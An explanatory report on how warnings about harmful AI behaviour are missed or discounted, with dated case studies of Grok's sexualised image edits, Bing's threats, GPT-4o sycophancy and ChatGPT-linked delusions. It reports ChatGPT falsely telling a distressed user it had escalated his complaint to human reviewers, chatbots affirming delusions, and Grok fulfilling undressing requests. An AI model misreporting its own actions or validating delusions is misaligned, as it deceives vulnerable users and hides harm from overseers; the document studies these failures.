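# Why early warnings of misuse and failure in deployed AI systems are missed or discounted

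## What counts as an early warning, and the steps it passes through

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders at the company received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

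Those emails were an early signal, meaning the first evidence, often thin, that an AI system in public use is failing in a harmful way or that someone is misusing it. By November the two reporters had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. A busy reader could have taken the emails for fan mail, since none of this was visible in them.

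Developers test their systems before release, but they can only test for problems they have thought of. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that real use exposes failures that no earlier assessment anticipated, because people attack the system, use it for things nobody planned, or run into behaviour that never appeared in testing. A company therefore learns about many of its product's faults after release, and about many of those from people outside the company.

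### The basic terms

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, propose a shared form for reporting problems in AI systems, and they begin by fixing the vocabulary. Their broadest word is *flaw*: a set of conditions or behaviours that makes it possible to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether anyone wrote the policy down or not. A flaw need not involve malice, and it need not have hurt anybody yet. An *incident* is an event in the world that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. (Longpre and colleagues define *vulnerability* in the same words. Safety engineers tend to use one term and security professionals the other.)

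Some chatbots flatter their users and agree with them regardless of the truth or the users' interests, a flaw that researchers call sycophancy. The flaw creates a hazard when someone prone to delusions uses such a chatbot. An incident has occurred if that person ends up in hospital after weeks of hearing a delusion confirmed.

*Misuse* means using an AI system to harm others or to break its rules. A *failure mode* is a repeatable way the system behaves harmfully, whether or not the user intends it.

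People in the field disagree about whether an event must cause harm to count as an "incident". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the definitions used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which an incident leads to actual harm and a hazard "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases, also includes near misses. Laws differ too, as Sidhu and colleagues show. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious harm that has happened. California's SB 53 also covers one kind of event that has not yet harmed anyone, in which a powerful model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so raises the risk of catastrophe.

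The disagreement matters here because most early signals concern hazards and near misses, and a reporting duty that applies only after harm has occurred comes too late to capture them. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

### Where signals come from

Users are the most obvious source of early warnings. They complain quickly when a product irritates them. In April 2025, for example, users mocked an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, for its flattery as soon as OpenAI released it. They probably complain less when the fault is pleasant, and someone with a delusion has little reason to report a chatbot that affirms it.

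Journalists and people posting on social media pull scattered cases together, though unevenly. Public incident databases depend on press coverage, so they miss whatever no one covered and give too much room to large English-speaking companies, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Risks Count?*. Companies' own disclosures do little to fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved, and the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them. (Such filings exist to inform investors, so the figure measures what companies disclose there and not what they know.)

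Outside researchers look for flaws and can usually describe them precisely, but many do not know where to report them. Staff often know first. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's language model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found some answers dangerous. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

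Automated classifiers score messages for signs of particular kinds of trouble. They cover far more text than any staff could read, but they check only for the kinds of trouble they were set up to detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A user slowly losing touch with reality is presumably harder for a machine to spot than a fault in a cloud service.

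Finally, a warning can come from a third party whom a user has harmed with the system's help. That person may have no account and may never see the conversation. One woman, who is suing OpenAI anonymously, alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. She also alleges that OpenAI took no action when she submitted a notice of abuse. OpenAI says that it suspended the man's account on April 8, 2026, when it first learned of the situation; she sued a day later, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Many victims never complain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, lists embarrassment and fear of further harm among the reasons people don't report AI-enabled fraud and abuse,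 and argues for offering several ways to report.

### Why misuse and failure are easy to confuse

The woman's complaint describes both misuse and failure in the same conversations. It alleges that a man used a chatbot to harass her, and that the chatbot fed his delusions about her and encouraged him to send her death threats. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists misuse and malfunction as separate categories of risk but cautions that a single risk may belong to both.

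Warnings of misuse and of failure reach a company in the same forms: a transcript, a screenshot, or an account that a classifier has marked. The transcript of a chatbot giving a dangerous answer may not show whether the person was seeking that answer, was writing a novel, or came across it by accident. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its automated systems may pick up a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. This is a good reason to have one intake that accepts everything. Longpre and colleagues built their form that way. Near the start, the person reporting answers whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, and it is normal to answer yes to both.

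Professional habit adds to the confusion. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) contrasts safety reports, which usually start from a harm and a model that went wrong, with security reports, which assume an attacker who exploits a system and an operator who is harmed by it. Someone trained in security will look for an attacker even when there isn't one, as with a sycophantic chatbot.

Mistaking misuse for model failure, or the reverse, leads to the wrong remedy. Banning an account stops one person but leaves the failure mode in place for everyone else, while retraining the model may do little to stop a determined abuser. The category also determines where people look. OpenAI was looking mainly for malicious users, but this trouble came from a model that agreed with ordinary ones. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign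 influence operations and child exploitation material, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, though the company also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health.

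### From noticing to remedy

Software companies have an established routine for handling vulnerability reports. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, published by CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates such reports, divides the routine into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix. AI companies follow similar steps, but validation is harder. An analyst can often confirm a software vulnerability by reproducing it, whereas somebody has to judge what a worrying conversation means, and somebody more senior or more expert may have to judge it again.

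OpenAI, for example, says it uses automated tools to *flag* messages or accounts that may involve violence, which marks them for possible review. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context and decide whether to dismiss it, give it low priority, ban the user or send it for deeper investigation. The company says it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and that banned users can appeal.

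A warning can be lost at any step, either because people *miss* it, meaning they never see it, or because they *discount* it, meaning they see it but give it too little weight.

| Step | What happens | Missed | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A person or a classifier comes across the behaviour | Nobody is looking where it occurs | Someone sees it and shrugs it off as a quirk |
| Report or flag | The person tells the company or the public, or the classifier marks the message | The report goes to an inbox that nobody reads | The company sends a stock reply and does nothing more |
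| Triage (sorting by urgency) | Staff or software rank the cases | The case sits unopened in a queue | A reviewer opens it and ranks it too low |
| Escalation | Staff pass the case to someone with more authority or expertise | The right specialist never hears of it | The specialist reads it and sets the bar for action too high |
| Decision | Someone chooses a response, which may be to do nothing | The decision-maker does not know that the evidence exists | The decision-maker knows, and lets other evidence outweigh it |
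| Remedy and check | The company makes a change and tests whether it worked | Nobody checks | The check turns up a remaining problem and the company treats the case as closed |

OpenAI's failure to search conversations for distress belongs in the top row, under "missed". The April 2025 update to GPT-4o belongs under "discounted", in the row for decisions. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had good scores on its standard evaluations and a trial in which a small number of users liked the new version. OpenAI launched the update and a week later called the decision "the wrong call". The people who made the decision already knew the testers' opinion, so more monitoring would not have helped, and they needed a rule for how much weight to give an opinion like that.

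"Discounted" is also the harder word to apply fairly, because people judge that a warning got too little weight after they know the outcome. Testers must sometimes feel uneasy about a version that turns out fine. How often that happens affects how bad the decision was, but OpenAI's account does not include a figure.

The same episode shows why the last step includes a check. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring an earlier version the next day. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was one of the recent updates that Altman had described as too sycophantic. *Response lag*, the time from the first public report of a problem to the developer's action, can therefore be measured to either the first action or the first action that worked.

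### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each step up to the decision works rather like an alarm. The people or software at that step either pass the warning on or let it drop, and behind the warning there either is a real problem or there isn't. That makes four possible outcomes. In a *hit*, the alarm sounds and the problem is real. In a *miss*, the problem is real and the alarm stays silent. A *false alarm* sounds with nothing behind it, and a *correct silence* is what it sounds like. (A "miss" in this sense covers both kinds of loss in the table. A warning that nobody saw and a warning that somebody discounted leave the alarm equally silent.)

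The alarm's threshold is the amount of evidence needed to set it off. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but flags more innocent material, such as a novelist's murder scene, a history student's question about a massacre, or a frightened person's question about a shooting in the news. Raising it has the opposite effect. To reduce both misses and false alarms, a company needs better evidence. One way to get it is to read more of the context, since a message that looks harmless alone may look different beside twenty others from the same user.

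False alarms use up reviewers' attention as well as their time. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies review their alert thresholds regularly to prevent alert fatigue, where reviewers see so many alerts that they stop taking them seriously. A very low threshold can therefore lead reviewers to dismiss real warnings that the system has flagged.

Companies also hear about many false alarms quickly, because people who have lost their accounts appeal. But they may learn of a miss only after someone gets hurt, if at all. Unless companies correct for this imbalance, it probably leads them to raise the threshold for an alarm.

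Sometimes the parties disagree about which of the four outcomes occurred. The plaintiff in the lawsuit over the alleged stalker claims that OpenAI's automated system flagged his account in August 2025 under the heading "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it, Bloomberg Government reports. According to the lawsuit, a human reviewer decided the next day that the suspension was a mistake. If so, the reviewer took the flag for a false alarm, while the plaintiff says it was a hit.

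## How long developers took to act in documented cases

Response lag depends on where the counting starts and where it stops, so describing one case properly takes four dates:

- *First public report*: the earliest dated post or article in which someone outside the company describes the behaviour.
- *First known awareness*: the earliest date on which, as far as the evidence goes, somebody at the company knew. The company may have known sooner, and outsiders usually learn this date late, from a leak or a lawsuit.
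- *First action*: the earliest change to the product, its rules or a user's account that addresses the behaviour. An apology does not count.
- *First action that worked*: the earliest change after which outsiders who tried could no longer easily get the same behaviour.

The time from the public report to a company's first action mostly shows how the company handles bad publicity. The time from when the company learned of the problem to its first effective action matters more to the people at risk, because it covers the whole period in which the company could have protected them but had not. Only repeated outside testing can establish the date of the first effective action, but few people do such testing, and most published accounts stop at the first action.

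### Grok: the first reports and the first fix

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns the social network X and makes the chatbot Grok, which has a public account there. In March 2025 X began letting users put questions to Grok in the replies under other people's posts, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. Grok posts its answers, pictures included, in the same thread.

By early May 2025, some X users were replying to women's photos by asking Grok to undress them. On May 6, *Kenyans on X raise alarm after users use Grok AI chatbot* (Gachie, 2025), published by the Kenyan news site Citizen Digital, described one case. A woman had asked people to edit the sunglasses out of her photo. Someone asked Grok to remove her clothes as well, and Grok posted the results under her picture. The same day, *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X* (Maiberg, 2025)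 reported the practice for the American news site 404 Media. *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* (Newcombe) reports that a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat had also noticed it, and found that Grok refused full nudity but would supply lingerie or a bikini. The West African fact-checking site DUBAWA later traced one altered photo to May 4, so the practice was at least two days old when the press reported it.

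X reacted almost at once. On images posted after May 7, Digital Camera World found, Grok answered such requests with "I can't help with that." Counted from the first news reports to the first action, the lag was one day. (Grok also posted a reply that admitted "a gap in our safeguards" and promised a review of policy. Newcombe quotes it, but it is a chatbot's output and nobody should read it as a company statement. X had not answered 404 Media's request for comment when the story ran.)

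The fix either didn't last or didn't cover much. One woman told DUBAWA that she had reported an altered picture of herself and that X replied that the post broke none of its rules, although X's policy forbids sharing intimate images of people without their consent. Her followers reported the account that had requested the picture, and X suspended it for a few minutes. In October 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Nigerian Men Are Using AI To Digitally Undress Women* (2025) reported that users were still tagging Grok with the same request under women's photos and that the altered pictures still appeared within minutes.

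The refusals that began around May 7 are good evidence that somebody at X or xAI knew about the problem by then. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* gives the fullest inside account. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees for the article, which ran in the Washington Post. From the spring of 2025 onwards, one person who worked with the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Two people said that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams also struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI, where the group responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of the year. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the reporters' detailed questions.

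X's older defences also suited the problem poorly. Platforms usually catch child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones, which would not include an image Grok had just made.

### The surge of December 2025

On December 24, 2025, Musk announced that X users could edit images and videos with Grok, which they could do without the original poster's knowledge. Dupré (2026), who kept a day-by-day timeline, writes in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* that requests to undress women and girls rose sharply between December 28 and 31. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and January 8, about 14 times the 311,762 it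 posted in the previous nine days.

Several groups tried to work out how many of these images were sexual, and they counted different things.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected about 20,000 of Grok's images from December 25 to January 1. Its report *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on January 5, found that 53% of the images contained people in minimal attire, most of them women. About 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger, though not necessarily undressed. Dupré reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh watched Grok's account for 24 hours on January 5 and 6 and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour.

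Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated conservatively that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 and classed 65% as sexualised, which scales up to about three million images over eleven days. It used a broader definition that included men and children and any picture of a person in swimwear or underwear.

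Converted to hourly rates, the estimates agree fairly well, at about 6,700 for Oh, 8,300 for the Times and 11,400 for the Center. The Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain, because the Center scaled it up from 101 such images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging who is a child could add further error.

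Nobody established how many of the three million images showed real people who had not consented. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center did not look at the prompts, so its total includes people whom Grok invented from a text description. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident monitor, nonetheless calls all three million non-consensual.

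Even by the lower estimate, Grok was publishing about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, so a delay of days mattered much more in January than it would have in May.

### The restrictions, and who tested them

Musk's first public response, on January 2, was a laughing emoji. The next day he wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content." He later said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. When "adversarial hacking" of prompts led to something unexpected, he said, "we fix the bug immediately". This account fits poorly with AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), an update to its first study, which reports that users needed no tricks because Grok made the images in response to simple, direct requests.

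On January 9, X limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers. (Conger and colleagues give the date as January 8, probably because of a time zone difference.) The number of images fell sharply, but paying users could still make the same pictures. AI Forensics objected that X was charging for the capability instead of removing it.

On January 14, X went further and announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images to put real people in revealing clothing, such as bikinis, for any user anywhere. It said that X and xAI would also block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

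AI Forensics looked again at Grok's output on X on January 13 and 14 and found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10% of images, down from about half. This is the best evidence that something changed, but the sample includes images from before and after the announcement, so the subscription limit or some unannounced change may explain part of the drop.

Outside X, much less had changed. On January 15, Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge reported that Grok's separate app and website still produced photorealistic nude images of real people, including for users in the UK, where the regulator had already opened an investigation. The Washington Post's reporters found that American users could still make such images in the app. On January 20, AI Forensics reported that Grok could still produce sexualised images of individuals.

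The largest later test covers only X. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, 2026 and examined about 50,000 in which it had made an image. An AI model picked out 2,643 suspicious cases, and a person checked every one. In 1,526 of the conversations, or 3.05%, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had supplied it. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 users who presented themselves as the person in the picture. These figures aren't comparable with AI Forensics' 10%, which counts scanty clothing regardless of what the user had asked for. The cases occurred throughout the five weeks, and their share passed 6% on one day.

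Fontana and colleagues also found that nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases. X could easily have banned nine accounts, which suggests that it was not looking very hard for repeat offenders two months after the scandal.

### What regulators did

Regulators responded quickly. On January 2, India's IT ministry demanded a report from X within 72 hours, and French prosecutors promised to investigate. On January 8, the European Commission extended an order requiring X to keep its internal documents about Grok. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok a few days later. Britain's regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on January 12 and continued it after X's announcement, which it called "a welcome development". California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14, and the Commission opened a formal investigation later that month.

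Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open when the regulator updated the case on October 14, nine months after it began. By then Ofcom had started deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article also cites a Reuters finding that Grok continued to sexualise people even when users said that the subjects had not consented. Before Ofcom can conclude that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply. X has changed its age checks since Ofcom found that users of unverified age could reach pornography.

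The European case was also unresolved in early December 2026, when the EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, doubts that Europe needed a new ban. European law already required X to assess the risks of its services every year, and she found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three reports. In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

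### How the answer changes with the dates

X acted one day after the news reports of May 6, 2025. It limited the tool to subscribers 248 days after those reports and announced the restrictions of January 14 after 253 days. The last two delays are 12 and 17 days if counted from December 28, when the surge began. No action had stopped the behaviour by March 27, 2026, the last day of Fontana and colleagues' sample and 325 days after the news reports.

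X could fairly argue for the December start, because the editing feature was new, the volume rose fourteenfold, and a company may reasonably treat a sudden surge differently from a low volume. The case for May is that users were already asking the same account for the same thing, and reports from the summer and autumn show that the first fix had failed well before the new feature arrived. X then made editing easier without having solved the problem. The May date seems right for judging how X responded to a warning, and the December date for judging how it handled an emergency.

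Two older cases at Microsoft have the same pattern of a quiet warning followed by a quick response to publicity.

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to the public on February 7, 2023. Within days users were posting conversations in which it insulted and threatened them. On February 17, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, which largely stopped the behavior. People then found a post on Microsoft's own support forum, dated November 23, 2022, in which a user complained that a chatbot called Sydney was misbehaving. Sydney was Microsoft's code name for an earlier version, which it had been testing in India. Microsoft set the five-question limit 86 days after that post.

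Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, told the company on December 1, 2023 that he had found a weakness in the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model inside Microsoft's image generator. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. On December 14 he published an open letter asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model, and he says Microsoft's lawyers then told him to take it down. Both companies said the technique he reported did not get past their safety systems. Microsoft tightened the tool's safeguards in late January 2024, after fake sexual images of Taylor Swift had spread on X. On March 6 CNBC published Jones's account, with examples of violent and sexual images the tool had produced. Two days later, 98 days after Jones's first report to Microsoft, CNBC reported that the company had blocked some of the prompts, although others still produced violent images.

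The table compares these cases with three involving ChatGPT: the GPT-4o update that made the chatbot flatter users, users' delusions, and the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, whose perpetrator had used the chatbot. The dates for those three come from OpenAI's statements and press reports.

| Case | First public report | First known awareness | First action | First action that worked | Lag from public report |
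|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok "undressing" images | May 6, 2025 | By about May 7, 2025 | About May 7, 2025 | On X, partly, by January 14, 2026; none shown for the app and website | 1 day to first action; 253 days to the partial fix |
| Microsoft image generator | December 14, 2023 | December 1, 2023 | Late January 2024 (celebrity images); by March 8, 2024 (Jones's examples) | None shown | About 6 weeks; 85 days |
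| Bing chatbot | November 23, 2022 | By February 15, 2023 | February 17, 2023 | February 17, 2023, for the most part | 86 days |
| GPT-4o flattery | April 25, 2025 | Before release | April 27, 2025 | April 28, 2025, disputed | 2 days; 3 days |
| ChatGPT and delusions | Early May 2025 | March 2025 | August 2025 | October 2025, by OpenAI's own tests | About 3 months; about 5 months |
| Tumbler Ridge | February 2026, after the attack | June 2025 | June 2025 (account ban) | None before the attack of February 10, 2026 | Cannot be counted |

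The usual definition measures lag from the first public report, and the last row shows its weakness. The public heard of the warning only after people had died, so this definition leaves out the eight months that matter. When the early signal is inside the company, the lag has to be measured from when the company became aware of it.

### The comparison with medicine

Lags are far longer in drug safety, a field that has had decades to work on the same problem. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, collected every drug they could find that was withdrawn because of side effects between 1953 and 2013. The median gap between the year of the first reported harm and the year of the first withdrawal anywhere was six years. A quarter of the drugs were withdrawn within about a year, while another quarter took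 15 years or more. The gap did not consistently shrink over the period.

Harm from a chatbot can be easier to trace and stop than harm from a drug, so this comparison does not show that AI companies are doing well. A doctor who sees liver failure in one patient on a new drug cannot tell whether the drug caused it, and collecting enough cases to find out can take years. Grok posted the pictures under its own name, so nobody needed to investigate whether it had made them. Withdrawing a drug may also leave patients without a treatment, whereas X could have switched off the chatbot feature in an afternoon and restored it later.

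The comparison also mixes two endpoints, a drug's withdrawal and an AI developer's first action. Withdrawal is a last resort, and regulators have often added warnings or restricted a drug's use years earlier. A withdrawal is therefore closer to the developer's first action that worked, and by that measure some of the AI cases have no end date yet.

Two other findings apply better to AI. In 72% of the withdrawals, the evidence consisted of anecdotal reports about individual patients, so regulators did act on weak evidence, though slowly. And 39% of the drugs left the market in only one country. X's promise to block certain images only where the law forbids them would similarly make people's protection depend on where the user lives.

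### Whether the measure is fair

The table includes only cases that became notorious. This probably makes developers look slower than they are, since a problem that a company fixes in a week rarely becomes well known. Digital Camera World mentions that an earlier version of Grok had reportedly produced pictures of Kamala Harris in a bikini and that the problem had reportedly been fixed, but no one seems to have recorded how long that took. The table also leaves out the cases with the longest lag, because a failure that nobody has noticed yet cannot appear in it. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and an average of these six cases would mean very little.

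Knowing the outcome also changes how the early reports look. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) had people read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who were not told how it ended gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. In a second experiment, he told people the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it, but the knowledge still raised their estimates. Participants were largely unaware of its influence.

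Roberta Wohlstetter had found the same difficulty in military intelligence. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she examined the signals American officials received before the Japanese attack of 1941. They had the relevant signals, but these were mixed in with many misleading or irrelevant ones, and which ones mattered became clear only after the attack.

People went looking for the Bing forum post after the chatbot had become a scandal. A company of Microsoft's size gets many complaints on its forums, and nobody has counted how many others from the same month sounded just as alarming and led to nothing. Microsoft had been warned in November 2022, but the post is weak evidence of negligence.

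The evidence is stronger in the Grok case. Gachie, Maiberg and DUBAWA all described exactly the behaviour that later spread, and they did so in 2025, before anyone knew about the surge. X also changed Grok within a day or so, which means somebody there had picked this warning out from the others. The former employees' accounts deserve more caution, because they spoke to the Washington Post after the scandal, and people's memories of giving a warning tend to become more definite once it has come true.

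Some warnings were followed by little of the harm they predicted. xAI gave Grok an image generator in August 2024, and users quickly made false pictures of politicians. Alejandra Caraballo, a civil rights lawyer at Harvard, called the tool "reckless" and "irresponsible", and Fortune (2024) reported fears about political disinformation with the US election three months away. The feared flood of persuasive fakes mostly did not appear. Meta said that December that AI content had made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study the limits of AI, reviewed 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

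Neither finding is specific to Grok, and Caraballo was right that its safeguards were thin. But if xAI had withdrawn the image generator that August to protect the election, many people would have called the withdrawal an overreaction after November, and no one would have known that it had prevented the images of 2026. A table of lags omits such cases. It shows the consequences of acting late but not those of acting on warnings that turn out to be wrong, so it cannot show how fast a company should act.

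### No dataset of response times

These problems would matter less if there were a few hundred cases instead of six, but no systematic public dataset of AI developers' response times appears to exist. The closest is a collection of 9,705 incident entries that Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues drew from three public archives for *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026). They used a language model to extract what companies, courts and governments reportedly did after each incident, then sorted the responses into types, one of which is avoidance and denial. They note that they recorded what the press reported and did not check whether the responses helped or whether anyone carried them out.

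In any case, their method makes it hard to measure how long developers took to act, because each entry relies on a single news article. An article published the week of a scandal cannot include a fix made eight months later.

Anyone building a proper dataset would have to define a first report in advance and search for it the same way in every case. They would need to include reports that didn't come true as well as those that did, and cases that are still unresolved. Statisticians call unresolved cases *censored* observations because the true lag is unknown but is at least as long as the time since the first report. Leaving them out makes developers look faster than they are. Medical researchers routinely handle the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

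The start date would be the hardest part of a developer's response time to establish. The OECD's entry on Grok dates the episode from December 29, 2025 to January 9, 2026. Using that entry alone would give a lag of 11 days.

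## How reports from users and researchers fail to reach those who can act

Most of the dates in the comparison of response lags come from news stories, but few people who have trouble with a chatbot speak to a journalist. Some write to the company instead, and outsiders rarely find out what happens to those messages. Two cases are exceptions because the people who complained kept the correspondence, which later became public.

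### Allan Brooks's reports

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, believed for about three weeks in May 2025 that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. ChatGPT encouraged both beliefs in a conversation of more than a million words and 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). Google's chatbot, Gemini, helped him stop believing them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, then read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission and published his analysis that October as *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

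Brooks first tried to complain through ChatGPT itself. When he wrote that someone needed to report the matter to OpenAI immediately, ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Brooks asked whether that was true, and ChatGPT answered that his distressed language had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it told him the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

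ChatGPT had made this up. It cannot send a conversation to a human reviewer or tell whether OpenAI's automated systems have flagged one, as Landymore notes in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Its claims were so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, wondered whether the company had added the ability after he left. He asked, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

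ChatGPT probably said it had escalated the complaint because a language model produces the kind of reply that fits the conversation, and a customer-service agent would say the same. But a person who believes that a report has gone in has little reason to send another. Brooks was sceptical enough to write to the company anyway. Nobody knows how many people accepted the same assurance and never contacted the company. Adler mentions another distressed user, a man who died in April 2025 and had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

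This looks like one of the easier faults to fix. The company can train the chatbot to say that it cannot forward complaints and to give the address of a form that reaches a person.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He said ChatGPT had told him the world's fate was in his hands, encouraged him to build science-fiction weapons, and urged him to warn the NSA and other government agencies about security flaws. He described a severe psychological effect, said he feared for other users, and offered the full transcripts. After exchanging messages with an automated system, he received a personal reply that told him how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him.

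He wrote back that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked support to escalate it immediately to the Trust and Safety or legal team. Support then sent a generic message about chatbots making things up and encouraged him to click the thumbs-down button under incorrect or problematic answers. The suggestion was odd because OpenAI had said in May of that year that ratings from those buttons had helped make GPT-4o too flattering, as users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

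One mishandled complaint would be weak evidence about a support desk that serves hundreds of millions of people. But Brooks wrote repeatedly, supplied evidence and named the team he needed, so it is hard to blame his wording. His report stopped at triage, where a person or software took it for a question about settings. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI also had classifiers that could have detected ChatGPT's excessive validation of Brooks, but that they were not connected to the rest of its safety work.

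An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress, for example by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks during long sessions. The statement Nolan quotes does not mention the support desk.

### Jane Doe's abuse notice

A woman suing OpenAI under the name Jane Doe over her former boyfriend's harassment wrote to the right address and got a sympathetic answer. Her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (Edelson PC, 2026), quotes much of the correspondence. Her lawyers wrote the complaint to win a case, and its claims remain allegations.

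According to the complaint, the man appealed as soon as OpenAI deactivated his account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" on August 28, 2025. OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day, "after carefully reviewing your account", and said it would not consider further requests. The next day it apologised for deactivating the account incorrectly and restored his access.

The man then complained to the Trust and Safety team that he had not got his paid subscription back. In one email he linked to a report, written by ChatGPT, that gave Doe's full name and scored her behaviour. The team replied with advice on logging in and asked for a screen recording. He answered that this was "a matter of life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers so fast that he had no time to read them. OpenAI restored the subscription. As with Brooks, staff answered the account question and did not address the rest.

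On November 13, Doe wrote to OpenAI's Trust and Safety team and to its support team. She identified the man by name and email address, said he was stalking her, described the false psychological reports, and asked for a permanent ban. Support replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that the company was carefully reviewing the information. She says she heard nothing more. Police arrested the man in January 2026, and he faces charges that include communicating bomb threats.

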